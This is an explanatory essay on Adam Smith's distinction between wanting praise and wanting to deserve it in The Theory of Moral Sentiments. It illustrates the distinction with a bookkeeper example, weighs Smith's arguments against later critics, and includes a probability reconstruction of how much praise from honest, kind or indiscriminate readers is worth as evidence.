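# Adam Smith on the love of praise and the love of praiseworthiness

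## What is the difference between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it?

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith (1723–1790) distinguished the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. The love of praise is the desire for other people's favourable sentiments. The love of praiseworthiness is the desire to deserve those sentiments, which a person can satisfy even if nobody ever feels them. Smith tied the wish to deserve praise to virtue, and he used the word "vanity" for pleasure in praise that one knows to be undeserved.

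A bookkeeper checks her firm's accounts and finds that it has paid a large invoice twice. The firm gets its money back. She would like her manager to notice, and preferably to praise her in front of her colleagues. She would also like to have done careful work. Usually both wishes are fulfilled together, so she has no reason to ask which one motivates her. But the manager may never hear about it, or may congratulate the wrong person, and then one wish can be fulfilled without the other.

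Smith's main discussion is in the second chapter of Part III. (Scholars cite the book by part, section, chapter and paragraph, omitting the section where a part has only one, so III.2.25 is paragraph 25 of that chapter.) At III.2.25 Smith distinguishes fact from norm. Praise and blame express what other people's sentiments about us are, while praiseworthiness and blameworthiness express "what naturally ought to be the sentiments of other people". Whether the manager admires the bookkeeper is a fact about him that we could learn by asking, but whether she is praiseworthy depends on her and what she did. Smith also calls a praiseworthy person "the natural and proper object of praise". He makes the same contrast when he says that people want to be loved and also to be lovely, which in his usage means fit for love.

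Smith uses "naturally" and "ought" together without distinguishing them, though the two words are in some tension. "Naturally" suggests a prediction about how people respond to a certain sort of conduct, while "ought" suggests a standard that their responses can fail to meet.

Smith makes the same distinction for blame. The dread of blame is the fear of other people's unfavourable sentiments, while the dread of blameworthiness is the fear of being a proper object of them, even if no one ever finds out. If the bookkeeper had made the double payment herself and hidden it, she would have escaped blame but still been blameworthy. If the manager had blamed her for a colleague's mistake, she would not have deserved it. However, Smith thought that unjust blame hurts a sensible person much more than unearned praise pleases one.

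### Four combinations of praise and desert

A person may or may not receive praise, and may or may not deserve it, which gives four cases. The table shows how someone with only one of the two desires would view each case.

| What happened | Love of praise | Love of praiseworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| She found the double payment, and the manager praises her | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| She found it, and nobody ever learns of it | Frustrated | Satisfied |
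| A colleague found it, and the manager praises her by mistake | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| A colleague found it, and nobody praises her | Frustrated | Frustrated |

When she did the work and the manager praises her for it, she gets praise, which she wanted for its own sake. She also gets evidence that she deserves it, because she had already looked over her own conduct and thought well of it, and now someone else agrees. Smith says that other people's praise in such a case strengthens our own sense of being praiseworthy.

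If nobody learns of a person's praiseworthy act, she can still take what Smith calls "real comfort" in having done it. She sees herself as people would see her if they were better informed. Her love of praise is still unsatisfied, and Smith does not dismiss it. He thinks that wanting praise that is really due is wanting no more than justice, and that very few people can be content with only the private knowledge that they have done well. So the love of praise is not a vice in itself, and a wise man may feel it.

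The manager, by contrast, is praising the bookkeeper for something she did not do. Smith says that someone who applauds us for what we did not do "applauds not us, but another person" (III.2.4), and he extends the point to motives. If the bookkeeper had found the double payment, but only because she was searching the ledger for something to use against a rival, praise for her conscientiousness would also be praise for another person. If she wanted only praise, she would have no reason to object, since the applause is real, but wanting to deserve it gives her a reason to tell the manager who found the error. Smith's wise man would think it base not to correct his admirers at once.

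In the last case she neither receives praise nor deserves it, so both desires are frustrated. She could satisfy the love of praise by hinting that she was the one who spotted the problem, but to satisfy the love of praiseworthiness she would have to read the next ledger more carefully. Smith makes this point about people in general at III.2.7, where he says that a desire for approval alone would have made us wish to appear fit for society, and that we needed a desire to be what ought to be approved of to make us anxious to be really fit.

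### The theory of feeling behind the distinction

Smith was a moral philosopher by profession, though he is best known for *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), a founding text of economics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith*, he studied at Glasgow under Francis Hutcheson, took the chair of logic there in 1751, and then moved to Hutcheson's former chair of moral philosophy. He wrote *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in that post, thought it the better of his two books, and kept revising it. The sixth edition, published in 1790, the year he died, has a much longer chapter on praise and praiseworthiness.

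Smith's book belongs to a school that philosophers now call sentimentalism. In the University of Illinois interview *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality* (2026), Ben-Moshe, a philosopher who works on Smith, describes sentimentalism as the view that moral judgements derive from the sentiments rather than from reason or external objects. Smith shared this view with his friend David Hume. In Part VII of his book, Smith asks what power of the mind makes us find one character agreeable and call it right, and find another disagreeable and call it wrong. He sorts earlier answers by whether they appeal to self-love, reason or sentiment. A philosopher who answers "reason" can treat the wrongness of cruelty much like an error in arithmetic, whereas Smith thinks we begin by feeling something. Hutcheson had thought so too, but he explained the feeling by a special moral sense,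 which Smith wanted to replace with sympathy.

Smith uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and anger, and not only pity. It depends on imagination, because we have no direct experience of what other people feel. Smith writes that when our brother is on the rack and we are at our ease, our senses will never inform us of what he suffers. We have to imagine ourselves in his place, and when we do, we feel something of the same kind, though weaker. For the same reason, a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope writhes and balances along with him.

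The spectator responds mainly to a person's situation, and less to the emotion he shows. We blush for a man who doesn't know he is being rude, and we grieve for someone who has lost his reason even as he sits laughing. We have little sympathy for an angry stranger until we know what provoked him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, sympathy in Hume works by contagion, as a feeling passes from one person to the next, whereas in Smith it works by projection. With projection, what a spectator feels on a person's behalf can differ from what that person feels, so Smith can describe a feeling as suited or unsuited to its occasion.

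Approval, which Smith calls approbation, comes from comparing a person's feeling with what the spectator feels when he imagines himself in her position. Suppose the bookkeeper is angry with the supplier, who had noticed the extra payment and kept quiet. The man at the next desk imagines himself in her position, finds that he would be about as angry, and thinks her anger reasonable. If she throws a stapler across the room and he feels only mild irritation, he thinks she has overdone it. To approve of someone's passions as suited to their objects, Smith says, "is the same thing as to observe that we entirely sympathize with them". The spectator has to notice that their feelings match, as well as share hers.

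Smith allows that approval can rest on a feeling we would usually have but don't have now. A man in a grave mood may approve of a joke without laughing at it, because he knows from experience that he usually laughs at jokes of that kind.

### The looking-glass and the two courts

Smith thought that we judge ourselves by the same method we use to judge other people, and that we could not have learned to do it alone. He imagines a human being who grows up without any company. Such a person would have desires and joys, but he would no more think about the merit of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he has no mirror for either. Society provides the mirror for his conduct, since other people's faces and behaviour show him whether they can enter into his feelings.

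In Smith's account, we start by criticising others and soon discover that they criticise us just as freely. That makes us anxious to know how far we deserve their criticism. So we examine our own conduct by asking how it would strike us if we were in their place, which Smith calls "the only looking-glass" in which we can see it with other people's eyes. In doing this, we divide ourselves into one part that acts and another that watches and judges.

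Real onlookers make poor judges, however, because they may not know the facts or may have something to gain. The observer whose verdict counts is therefore an imagined one, the impartial spectator, who knows the facts and has no stake in the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a feeling deserves moral approval if and only if such a spectator would share it. In the bookkeeper's office, the spectator would know which of the staff opened the ledger that evening and why, and his bonus would not depend on the answer.

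At III.2.31–32 Smith describes the resulting arrangement as two courts. Nature has made man the judge of mankind, he says, but only in the first instance. This lower court is "the man without", his name for the judgement of the actual people around us. We can appeal its sentence to "the man within", which is conscience, or the supposed impartial and well-informed spectator. The lower court's authority comes from our desire for actual praise and fear of actual blame, while the higher court's comes from our desire to have the qualities we admire in other people and our dread of having the ones we despise.

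The man within, as the higher court, can overturn other people's verdicts in either direction. When the manager praises the bookkeeper for her colleague's work, he can spoil her pleasure by reminding her that she did not earn the praise. When the manager blames her for her colleague's slip, he can acquit her. He is not always steady enough to do so, and for innocent people whom everyone condemns, Smith adds a still higher tribunal, that of God. The phrase "impartial spectator" can likewise refer to judges at different levels. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* presents ordinary people, as immediate judges of one another, as the lowest kind of impartial spectator and, on a theological reading, God as the highest.

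### How can approval be undeserved?

A philosopher who rests morality on reason can easily explain the manager's mistaken praise. Desert is a fact that reason can discover, and the manager has missed it. Smith can't use that explanation. He says at III.1.7 that to deserve love and to deserve reward are the great marks of virtue, but that these marks "have an immediate reference to the sentiments of others". Virtue is amiable because it excites love in other people, and meritorious because it excites their gratitude. If that is all there is to deserving approval, then the bookkeeper whom the manager praises by mistake would seem to deserve it, since the manager does approve of her.

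Sivertsen (2017) notes in *Love Redirected* that Smith's position looks odd at first: other people are praising us, yet we get no satisfaction from it because we think they would not. The oddity disappears once we add that they would not praise us if they knew what we know. Smith allows for this in Part III, where he says that our judgement of ourselves always refers to what the judgement of others is, to what it would be upon a certain condition, or to what we imagine it ought to be. The manager's praise is undeserved because it would not be given if the facts were known, and we can explain this using only people's sentiments and better information. The man who approves of a joke he is too glum to laugh at relies, in much the same way, on a feeling he would have.

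That explains why praise given in ignorance is undeserved, but it helps less when everybody knows the facts. Suppose instead that a customer had paid the firm twice. The bookkeeper notices but says nothing, and the firm keeps the money. Her colleagues know exactly what she did and why, and they buy her a drink. If their admiration is still undeserved, it must be because they ought not to feel it, and we can't explain that "ought" by what they would feel if they knew more. The obvious reply is that an impartial spectator, unlike her colleagues, doesn't stand to gain from the money and so would not share their admiration. But his refusal is also a feeling, and an imagined one, so we still need a reason to give it more weight than theirs.

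## How does Smith argue that these are two desires and not one?

Even if we knew why the impartial spectator's approval counts for more than the colleagues', people would still have to care about it. Sivertsen points out that without a love of praiseworthiness, a person could know what was right and have no desire to pursue it. So Smith needs to show that people want to deserve praise, and not just as a way of getting it. His definitions establish only that being praised and deserving praise are different things to want.

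Smith states his thesis cautiously. He says at III.2.2 that the love of praiseworthiness is "by no means derived altogether from the love of praise", and that the two are distinct "in many respects". He gives five arguments for this, against the view that people want only favourable opinions and that any apparent wish to deserve them is the same desire in different circumstances. To refute that view, he has to find feelings or conduct that a desire for favourable opinions can't explain.

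### Praise for someone else's work

At III.2.4 Smith argues from cases like the manager's mistake. Praise gives us little pleasure when we know we haven't earned it. If we wanted only praise, it would please us whether or not we had earned it, so we must want something that unearned praise doesn't supply. Smith's example is a woman who wears face paint and receives compliments on her complexion. He thinks the compliments ought to mortify her by reminding her of what people would feel if they saw her real skin.

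The weak point in Smith's argument is his claim about pleasure, which he makes at different strengths within one paragraph. Unearned praise gives "little pleasure", then leaves our satisfaction "far from being complete", then gives "no sort of satisfaction". Only the milder versions are believable. Smith allows at III.2.15 that a man may take some "well-founded pleasure" in learning that people thought him capable of something he didn't do. He describes the painted woman's feelings only as what "one should imagine" and what "we should expect". In the same paragraph he admits that liars and coxcombs do enjoy applause they haven't earned, and that such people are common.

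Brennan, in *Self-esteem and social esteem* (2020), draws the opposite conclusion from the example. The care that people give to hairdressers, tailors and manicurists suggests to him that most of us share the woman's folly. The example is also a poor one because a woman born with a fine complexion has done nothing to earn compliments on it, whereas the woman who paints her face has at least taken some trouble.

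Brennan also separates insincere praise from sincere but mistaken praise, which Smith does not distinguish. In one case, a speaker overhears a colleague call his seminar paper mediocre, and an hour later the same colleague praises it extravagantly. The speaker can hardly enjoy that. In the other case, the speaker has realised under questioning that his paper contains a serious flaw, but the colleague has missed it and sincerely admires the paper. Brennan finds it "entirely plausible" that the speaker enjoys this praise. Only the second case tests Smith's claim, since insincere praise would disappoint even someone who wanted only to be thought well of.

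On its own, the argument from undeserved praise is weak, because Smith's opponent can explain the speaker's discomfort without a separate love of praiseworthiness. Many speakers would probably enjoy the mistaken praise and feel slightly sick at the same time. But the speaker may feel sick because he is afraid that his colleague will read the paper again. Or he may want people to admire him as he actually is, in which case admiration for a flawless paper is not admiration for him. Smith's own remark that such people applaud "another person" suggests this second explanation. A desire for accurate praise is more specific than a desire for praise, but it is still a desire for other people's sentiments, and someone who had it might not care about merit that nobody would ever notice.

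### Merit that nobody notices

At III.2.5, Smith describes someone who behaves well, knows that nobody will ever find out, and is still pleased to have done it. This person receives no praise, so the pleasure must come from satisfying a desire other than the love of praise.

This is a better argument, but Smith's explanation of how the pleasure arises creates a problem for it. The person anticipates the applause that better-informed people would give him, and "applauds and admires himself by sympathy" with sentiments that nobody has. Smith compares him to men who have thrown away their lives for fame after death. He writes, "Those applauses which they were never to hear rung in their ears." He sees no great difference between approval that comes too late for us to enjoy and approval that never comes, but would come if the world understood what we had done. If posthumous fame can move men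 to die, he thinks, we shouldn't be surprised that people value hidden merit.

The comparison helps Smith's opponent, because a soldier who dies for renown still wants praise, even if it comes after his death. If he learned that the dispatches would be lost and his name forgotten, he might well stay in the trench. And if the bookkeeper's private satisfaction resembles his, perhaps she too loves praise and settles for imagining it. *Dissing The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (Klein, 2018) collects objections from twenty-six critics, including a related one from the French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy. He argued that Smith's abstract spectator doesn't exist, so the spectator's sentiments are "wholly fictitious" and anyone who consults them is consulting only his own.

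But the bookkeeper can't take comfort in any imaginary applause. On the train home she could picture the whole office cheering her for finding the double payment, when in fact her colleague found it. For most people this daydream wouldn't be as satisfying as the deed, because the comfort depends on believing that they really did it. If the bookkeeper wanted imagined praise, the daydream would do just as well. A mother travelling for work may calm herself by picturing her child asleep at home, but she wants the child to be safe, and the picture would be no use to her if she heard that the child was in hospital. Similarly, imagined applause may be how the bookkeeper feels her satisfaction without being what she desires.

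That answers the charge, at least for people whose comfort does depend on the facts. Whether they have two desires depends partly on how we count. Sivertsen treats both loves as forms of a single desire for mutual sympathy. In the love of praise we seek other people's sympathy, and in the love of praiseworthiness we seek our own, when we judge ourselves as an impartial spectator would. Smith could accept this, since he says that the two loves are akin. Wanting to please one's mother and wanting to please one's employer are both wishes to please, but a person may still have to choose between them. Sivertsen illustrates such a choice with the Lord Chief Justice in Shakespeare's *Henry IV, Part 2*, who seems once to have sent Prince Hal to prison. When Hal becomes king, the judge has every reason to fear him but still refuses to beg forgiveness for what he thinks he did rightly, which a wish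 to be on good terms with the king can't explain.

### The criminal nobody suspects

At III.2.9 Smith argues that people dread blameworthiness as well as blame. Someone who feared only blame would relax once he was certain that nobody would find him out. But people who have done something terrible don't relax, Smith says, even when they are sure of secrecy and can bring themselves to believe that there is no God to punish them. They feel the dread of blameworthiness as shame for lesser improprieties, and as horror and remorse for "enormous crimes". Smith adds that men who had planned their crimes so coolly as to avoid all suspicion have sometimes confessed and gone to their deaths.

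This is the strongest of the five arguments, because a confession is an act that does the person who confesses great harm. A murderer who confesses to a magistrate brings on himself exactly what a fear of blame would make him avoid. An opponent might dismiss the bookkeeper's quiet satisfaction as a pleasant daydream, but cannot explain the confession that way.

A guilty man whom nobody suspects may confess to end the suspense. His secret could still come out, and Smith says that he "still trembles at the thought of what he would suffer" if people knew. Smith's confessors also hope that their neighbours will feel compassion instead of horror and, if possible, forgive them, so the desire for favourable sentiments may be part of the motive. It is unlikely to be the whole motive, because an unsuspected man already has his neighbours' good opinion, which is probably more favourable than anything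 they will feel for him at his execution. Smith says that such men also hope "to consider themselves as less worthy of hatred and resentment", which a good reputation could not help them do.

Smith's evidence is thin, though. He names no one who confessed, and criminals who feel no remorse don't come forward, so his evidence leaves them out. He also grants that common thieves and highwaymen often feel none. He has therefore given us reason to think only that some people dread blameworthiness. Nor does it follow that these people love praiseworthiness, since someone might be desperate not to be hateful without much wishing to be admirable.

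Brennan offers evidence about more ordinary secrets. Munger and Harris (1989) observed women in public lavatories in New York and found that 80% washed their hands when someone else was present, but only 40% did when alone. A woman who doesn't wash her hands knows she hasn't, so a strong wish to be clean, rather than to seem clean, should have had the same effect in both conditions. Brennan makes the same point with the story of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, whose ring makes him invisible and so exposes him to temptation. Brennan argues that the story would not be compelling if people wanted to be virtuous more than they wanted to appear so.

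Brennan is attacking a bolder claim than the one at III.2.2. At III.2.7 Smith says that in "every well-formed mind" the wish to deserve approval seems to be the stronger of the two. The handwashing figures do count against that as a description of people in general, though a stranger at the next basin may remind us of our duty as well as shame us into it. Smith could reply that well-formed minds are rare, but then we learn little from his claim about everyone else. The figures don't count against the existence of the desire, since four women in ten washed with nobody there, but they give it little support because people also wash their hands to avoid falling ill.

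### Being fit for society and appearing fit

Smith's argument from social life, at III.2.6–7, relies on the difference between appearing fit for society and being fit for it. He says that nature gave human beings an original desire to please, but that this desire alone would have produced only "the affectation of virtue" and "the concealment of vice". So nature, he concludes, also gave them the love of praiseworthiness.

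Smith is right that people who desire only approval may settle for seeming good, though how often they can do so depends on how much others can see of their conduct. If an auditor checks all of a bookkeeper's records, the easiest way for her to seem honest is to be honest. But if he never opens the petty-cash book, she can steal petty cash and still seem honest, and every society has many such opportunities for undetected wrongdoing.

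But even if society would benefit from people wanting to be praiseworthy, it doesn't follow that they do. When Smith writes "Nature, accordingly, has endowed him" with this desire, he relies on his belief that a wise Author of nature equipped human beings for the life they were meant to lead. A reader who shares that belief can accept the inference. Natural selection can't simply take the Author's place in the argument. Traits generally spread because they benefit those who have them, or their relatives, and by Smith's own reasoning a convincing show of virtue might bring an individual most of the benefits of real virtue with less sacrifice.

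The argument is stronger as an inference from observation. We might say that people often behave well when nobody is watching, and that a wish to be really fit for society best explains this. The argument then depends on how often they do so, and on whether habit, religion or self-interest would explain it equally well. Smith shows at III.2.7 that the desire would be useful, but his reasoning there doesn't settle either question.

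Dugald Stewart, Smith's admirer and biographer, turned the same contrast against him. Bonar (1926), in *"The Theory of Moral Sentiments," by Adam Smith, 1759*, quotes Stewart's concession that the pleasure of mutual sympathy may account for "a man's assuming the appearance of virtue", and for good manners, but not for right and wrong. Smith agrees with Stewart that wanting other people's approval can only make us appear virtuous, but he thinks a theory built on sympathy can explain more than that. Bonar thinks that what Smith says about conscience goes "far beyond mere respectability", but he too finds it hard to justify in terms of sympathy. James Mill, whom Klein also quotes, complained that Smith had "eloquently described, but not explained" the love of praiseworthiness. That is a fair complaint about III.2.7, where Smith says that nature gave us the desire because we needed it but doesn't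 explain how anyone comes to have it.

### Admiring other people

Smith had already offered an explanation at III.2.3, where he starts from our judgements of others. We admire people whose character we approve of, and this makes us want to be like them, a desire he calls emulation. Suppose that the bookkeeper, as a trainee, noticed an older clerk who never went home with an account unreconciled. Nobody else had noticed, so the clerk had no reputation to envy, but the trainee wanted to be that careful. If her desire came from admiring the clerk's carefulness, it had a source other than the desire for praise.

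Smith's wording is ambiguous at the crucial step. He says that admiration disposes us to become "the objects of the like agreeable sentiments", which might mean only that we want to be admired. A teenager who idolises a singer, for example, may want the singer's voice or just the crowds. Smith resolves the ambiguity by adding that we can't be content merely with being admired for what others are admired for, but "must at least believe ourselves to be admirable" for it. When he returns to the point at III.2.9, he writes "proper objects", which is the wording he needed in the first place. He also exaggerates when he says that admiration necessarily has this effect, since most people can admire a lion tamer without wanting to be one. But his argument requires only that it sometimes does, and most readers will remember a case of their own.

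Brennan draws another objection from the phrase "at least believe". He argues that people who badly wanted to be admirable would take care to find out whether they were, but people flatter themselves instead. Mezulis and colleagues (2004) pooled more than 250 experiments and found an unusually large bias in people's own favour. Brennan also cites a survey in which 68% of the faculty at the University of Nebraska placed themselves in the top quarter of teachers. Smith knew about this weakness and blamed it for half the disorders of human life. Brennan concludes that the desire to be worthy of esteem can't be very strong.

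That seems right about the desire's strength, but the same evidence may support Smith's claim that the desire exists. A lecturer who cared only about other people's opinions would have to fool his students and colleagues, but he would lose nothing by seeing himself as he was. If he fools himself too, he presumably wants to think that he deserves their esteem. The opponent can still reply that people who believe their own story tell it more convincingly.

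### When the motives mix

Smith also argues against the opposite mistake of treating the love of praise as only a wish for evidence of one's merit. His example at III.2.24 is a man who bribes the judges in his own lawsuit. Their unanimous verdict can't assure him that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to find that out, he would never have bribed them, but he also wanted to win. In the same way, Smith says, if we valued praise only as proof of praiseworthiness, we would never try to get it by unfair means. People do try, including some "very much above the common level", so they must want praise for its own sake. The argument is tight and doesn't depend on anyone's report of their feelings. It also qualifies Smith's suggestion at III.2.3 that the love of praise derives in great measure from the love of praiseworthiness.

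The two desires usually operate together. Someone who does a praiseworthy thing may also want the praise it deserves, or somewhat more than it deserves. At III.2.26 Smith admits that the agent himself often can't tell how far each desire moved him, and that other people almost never can. They judge by their habits of thought and by whether they like him. If the bookkeeper stays late to check the ledger while her manager is still at his desk, a rival will say she is showing off, a friend will say she is conscientious, and she may not be sure of her motive herself.

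This admission weakens the arguments that rest on how people feel about unearned praise, unnoticed merit and secret guilt. If the bookkeeper can't tell which desire kept her at her desk, she may also be wrong about which one her satisfaction comes from. The admission also leaves open the view that all such conduct comes from vanity, which is held by those Smith calls "splenetic philosophers", including Bernard Mandeville.

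Still, we may learn things from many acts that we can't learn from one. If the manager starts going home at five and the bookkeeper keeps checking ledgers that nobody else will open, the love of praise explains less of her behaviour each week. Smith also observes, at III.2.28, that some people seem indifferent to praise once they are satisfied that they deserve it, while others care much less about deserving it than about getting it. If he is right, the two desires vary separately from person to person, which a single desire could not do. To check this, we would have to watch the same people with and without an audience, but the handwashing figures compare one group of women with another.

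## When should other people's praise and blame count?

Other people's opinions can be useful to someone who wants to deserve praise, because she may not know whether she deserves it. If the bookkeeper checks the ledgers because she wants to do careful work, the manager's admiration doesn't make her work any more careful, but it may help her judge whether it was careful. Smith says at III.2.16 that other people's agreement matters to us in proportion as we are "more or less uncertain" about our own judgements.

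Smith's example is a man who loses his temper on a friend's behalf and afterwards fears that he went too far, because the person he attacked may have been less guilty than he thought. He knows that he meant well, but he can't tell from that whether he acted well, so he badly wants to hear what others think. Their approval is "the most healing balsam" to him and their disapproval is poison. He would care less if he were satisfied with every part of his conduct. At III.1.5 Smith adds that censure hurts us twice as much when we already doubt ourselves, unless we have "shaken hands with infamy" and stopped caring.

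These remarks describe how much other people's opinions matter to us, not how much they should. But they suggest a sensible rule: someone who is unsure of her conduct may have more to learn from other people's praise and blame than someone who has good reason to be sure.

### Poets and mathematicians

Smith applies this idea to writers and mathematicians at III.2.18–23. He says that we can judge how good a poem is only by "a certain nicety of taste", and that such judgments always seem somewhat uncertain, whereas in mathematics a proof can settle how good the work is. He therefore expects poets to be more anxious about public opinion than mathematicians are, and he thinks experience confirms this.

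Smith says that the French dramatist Racine gave up writing for the stage because the public was cool towards *Phèdre*, which Smith thought perhaps the finest tragedy in any language. Racine often told his son that the most paltry criticism had always hurt him more than the highest praise had pleased him. The English poet Thomas Gray was reportedly so hurt by a parody of two of his odes that he never again attempted a major work. Smith contrasts them with Robert Simson of Glasgow, who had taught him, and Matthew Stewart of Edinburgh, the father of his critic Dugald Stewart. Neither man seemed to feel "even the slightest uneasiness" when the public neglected some of his most valuable work. Smith had also heard that the public ignored Newton's *Principia* for several years, and he supposes that this never disturbed Newton's peace for even a quarter of an hour.

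Smith thinks the difference may affect their morals too. Poets form cabals that promote their members' work and run down everyone else's. He accuses Racine of leading one in France and Joseph Addison of leading another in England to keep down Alexander Pope. Mathematicians have little reason to scheme, so they live on good terms and are pleased by praise but not much upset when it doesn't come.

Smith's examples are unreliable. Racine had other reasons to leave the theatre, including a new post as royal historiographer and a return to religion. Gray seems to have taken the parody well, and we have little reason to think Addison gathered his friends to harm Pope. Newton is a particularly bad example of calm. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society, of which he was president, considered whether he or Leibniz had invented the calculus first, and Newton secretly drafted much of its report. He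 must already have known what he had discovered, but he wanted the credit for it.

The comparison also leaves out money. Simson and Stewart were professors, whose salaries didn't depend on the popularity of their theorems, while a playwright needs an audience to earn a living. And a proof can assure a mathematician that her theorem is true, but not that it is important, so Smith overstates the case when he says that mathematicians may have "the most perfect assurance" of both.

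These objections still allow a narrower claim, that other people's opinions tell us less when we can check the work ourselves. The bookkeeper can see whether the ledger balances, but she may be a poor judge of whether her letter to the supplier was rude, so a colleague's opinion of the letter is worth having.

### The bribed judges

Smith says at III.2.24 that our doubts about our merit should make us want to know other people's opinion, but should not make us pursue a favourable one by "intrigue and cabal". The bookkeeper who is uncertain of her merit therefore has a reason to find out what her colleague thinks. If she made sure that he thought well of her, she could learn nothing from his opinion, just as the litigant who bribed his judges could learn nothing from their verdict.

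The judges would have found for him whether he was right or wrong. A poet in a cabal has much the same problem. No money changes hands, but his friends praise his poems in return for his praise of theirs.

Smith gives no numbers, but we can reconstruct the point with elementary probability. Suppose a poet thinks there is a 50% chance that her new poem is good. She shows it to an honest reader who praises 80% of the good poems he sees and 20% of the bad ones. Out of a thousand poems, half of them good, he would praise 400 good ones and 100 bad ones. Four-fifths of the poems he praised would be good, so his praise should raise her confidence in her poem to 80%.

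Another reader praises everything. He would praise all thousand poems, of which 500 are good, so his praise leaves her confidence at 50%. A third reader, who is kind but a little more selective, praises 95% of good poems and 80% of bad ones. He would praise 475 good poems and 400 bad ones, so his praise should raise her confidence only to about 54%.

| Reader | Praises good poems | Praises bad poems | Her confidence if he praises hers | Her confidence if he doesn't |
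|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Kind | 95% | 80% | About 54% | 20% |
| Praises everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

The value of praise as evidence depends on how much more often the reader praises good poems than bad ones. The honest reader is four times as likely to praise a good poem, while the kind reader is only about 1.2 times as likely. The arithmetic is the same whether his generosity comes from affection, cowardice or, if the reader is an AI assistant, training. The kind reader's silence, which people with polite friends learn to notice, is as informative as the honest reader's. He withholds praise from 25 of the 500 good poems and 100 of the 500 bad ones, so if he returns the poet's work without praise, her confidence that it is good should fall to 20%.

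Now suppose she is a mathematician and already 99% sure that her proof is correct. Praise from a reader who is equally good at judging proofs would raise her confidence to about 99.7%, and if he didn't praise the proof, her confidence would fall only to about 96%. That supports Smith's rule that other people's opinions matter more when we are less certain. However, the rule covers only our own uncertainty, and the poet also needs to know how well her reader distinguishes good poems from bad.

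She also needs to know whether her readers formed their opinions separately. If two honest readers praise the poem without discussing it, she should be about 94% confident. If the second praises it only because the first did, she should stay at 80%. Praise from a cabal of thirty may therefore be no better evidence than praise from one reader, and it is no evidence at all if the members praise everything their friends write.

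The reconstruction treats a poem's goodness as separate from anyone's reaction to it, which Smith would have to justify because he bases judgement on feeling. It also assumes that the poet wants praise only for what she can learn from it. Brennan objects that Smith overlooks some advantages of thinking too well of oneself. A beginner who knew how bad her first poems were might give up before writing a good one. She therefore has a reason to welcome kind readers' praise, but not to believe it, and it will probably encourage her less once she notices how kind they are.

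### Why unjust blame hurts more

Smith says that a man who knows he is innocent usually isn't as calm about a false accusation as Simson was about neglect, so people must care about praise and blame as more than evidence. A wise man rejects praise he hasn't earned, but a serious false charge can wound even someone "of more than ordinary constancy". Cicero had complained that many people are inconsistent because they despise glory and yet can't bear unjust reproach. Smith agrees that this looks inconsistent, but thinks human nature makes it unavoidable.

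Part of Smith's explanation is that pain generally pushes us further below our ordinary state than the corresponding pleasure lifts us above it. But this also applies to deserved praise and blame, so it can't explain why the difference should be even greater when they are undeserved, as he thinks it is.

His better explanation is that we can get rid of false praise by denying it, but denying false blame may not work. If the manager credits the bookkeeper with her colleague's work, she can tell him the truth and he will believe her, because people seldom disown merit that is really theirs. If he accuses her of stealing from the petty cash, her denial is no evidence of her innocence, because a thief would deny it too. She is also angry with the manager and can do nothing about it, and Smith thinks that no feeling torments us more than violent resentment that we can't satisfy.

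Smith also suggests that a false accusation can make an innocent person doubt himself. He knows what he has done, but "scarce any man can know perfectly what he himself is capable of doing". The bookkeeper is certain that she didn't take the money, but she may remember an afternoon when she was short of cash and looked at the tin for slightly too long. If her friends trust her, the memory won't trouble her much, but if they suspect her, she may begin to wonder what they have seen in her. So blame can matter as evidence about her character even when she learns nothing from it about the deed.

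This would explain why Smith expects the young to take slander harder than the old. In III.3 he says that old people can despise it because they are firmly confident in their "well-tried and well-established characters". He would dislike the same indifference in a young person, who "neither can nor ought" to have such confidence. Here he does say how much blame should count. In line with the rule about uncertainty, it should count for more with people who have had less chance to find out what they are like.

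There is also a practical reason to care what others think. Smith says at III.2.29 that a wise man may neglect praise even when he most deserves it, but will try hard to avoid even the appearance of guilt, as long as he needn't do wrong or neglect a duty to avoid it. The bookkeeper can ask a colleague to countersign each petty cash withdrawal without being vain, because she is protecting herself from an accusation she couldn't easily disprove.

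Smith's example of unjust blame at its worst is Jean Calas, a Protestant in Toulouse. His eldest son, who had considered becoming a Catholic, was found dead, apparently by suicide. A court convicted Calas of murdering him and had Calas broken on the wheel in March 1762. Voltaire took up the case, and in 1765 another court declared Calas innocent. Smith lived in Toulouse in 1764–5 and probably heard the story he tells at III.2.11 there. Just before the executioner threw Calas into the fire, a monk urged him to confess, and Calas asked, "can you yourself bring yourself to believe that I am guilty?"

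Smith thinks the disgrace distressed Calas even more than the cruelty of his death. We can't be sure of that from one reported sentence, which may have been only a denial of the charge. But if Smith is right, the blame hurt Calas even though he knew he hadn't killed his son, so it didn't hurt him as evidence of guilt. He also doesn't sound like a man who was wondering what he might be capable of. He wanted at least one person to believe him. Smith needs the dread of blame itself to explain this, just as he needed the dread of blameworthiness to explain why an unsuspected murderer might confess.

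### When everyone condemns

Calas found no peace, even though the man within, the higher of Smith's two courts, should have acquitted him. Smith says at III.2.32 that this imagined spectator gives his opinion in our favour only "with fear and hesitation" when all the real spectators are violently against us, because he tries to see our conduct through their eyes. His verdict may stay the same, but it no longer calms us. Smith compares him to the demigods of the poets, who are partly immortal and partly mortal.

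Smith had sounded more confident in 1759. Gilbert Elliot worried that virtue would depend on popular opinion if we learn our moral ideas from society, and Smith replied that conscious virtue could "support itself under the disapprobation of all mankind" (Matson, 2021, *God, Commerce, and Adam Smith*). In the passage about the demigod, which he added for the 1790 edition, he accepts that such virtue often can't.

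Smith treats this wavering as a weakness, in which conscience gives way to the judgements of "ignorant and weak man". It did not help Calas. But by Smith's own rule about uncertainty, we should sometimes waver. Suppose the manager thinks himself firm but fair, and six of his staff separately tell him that he is a bully. Although he knows better than they do whether he took the petty cash, they know better what it is like to work for him. If no amount of blame could shake his conscience, he would be content, but his staff would suffer.

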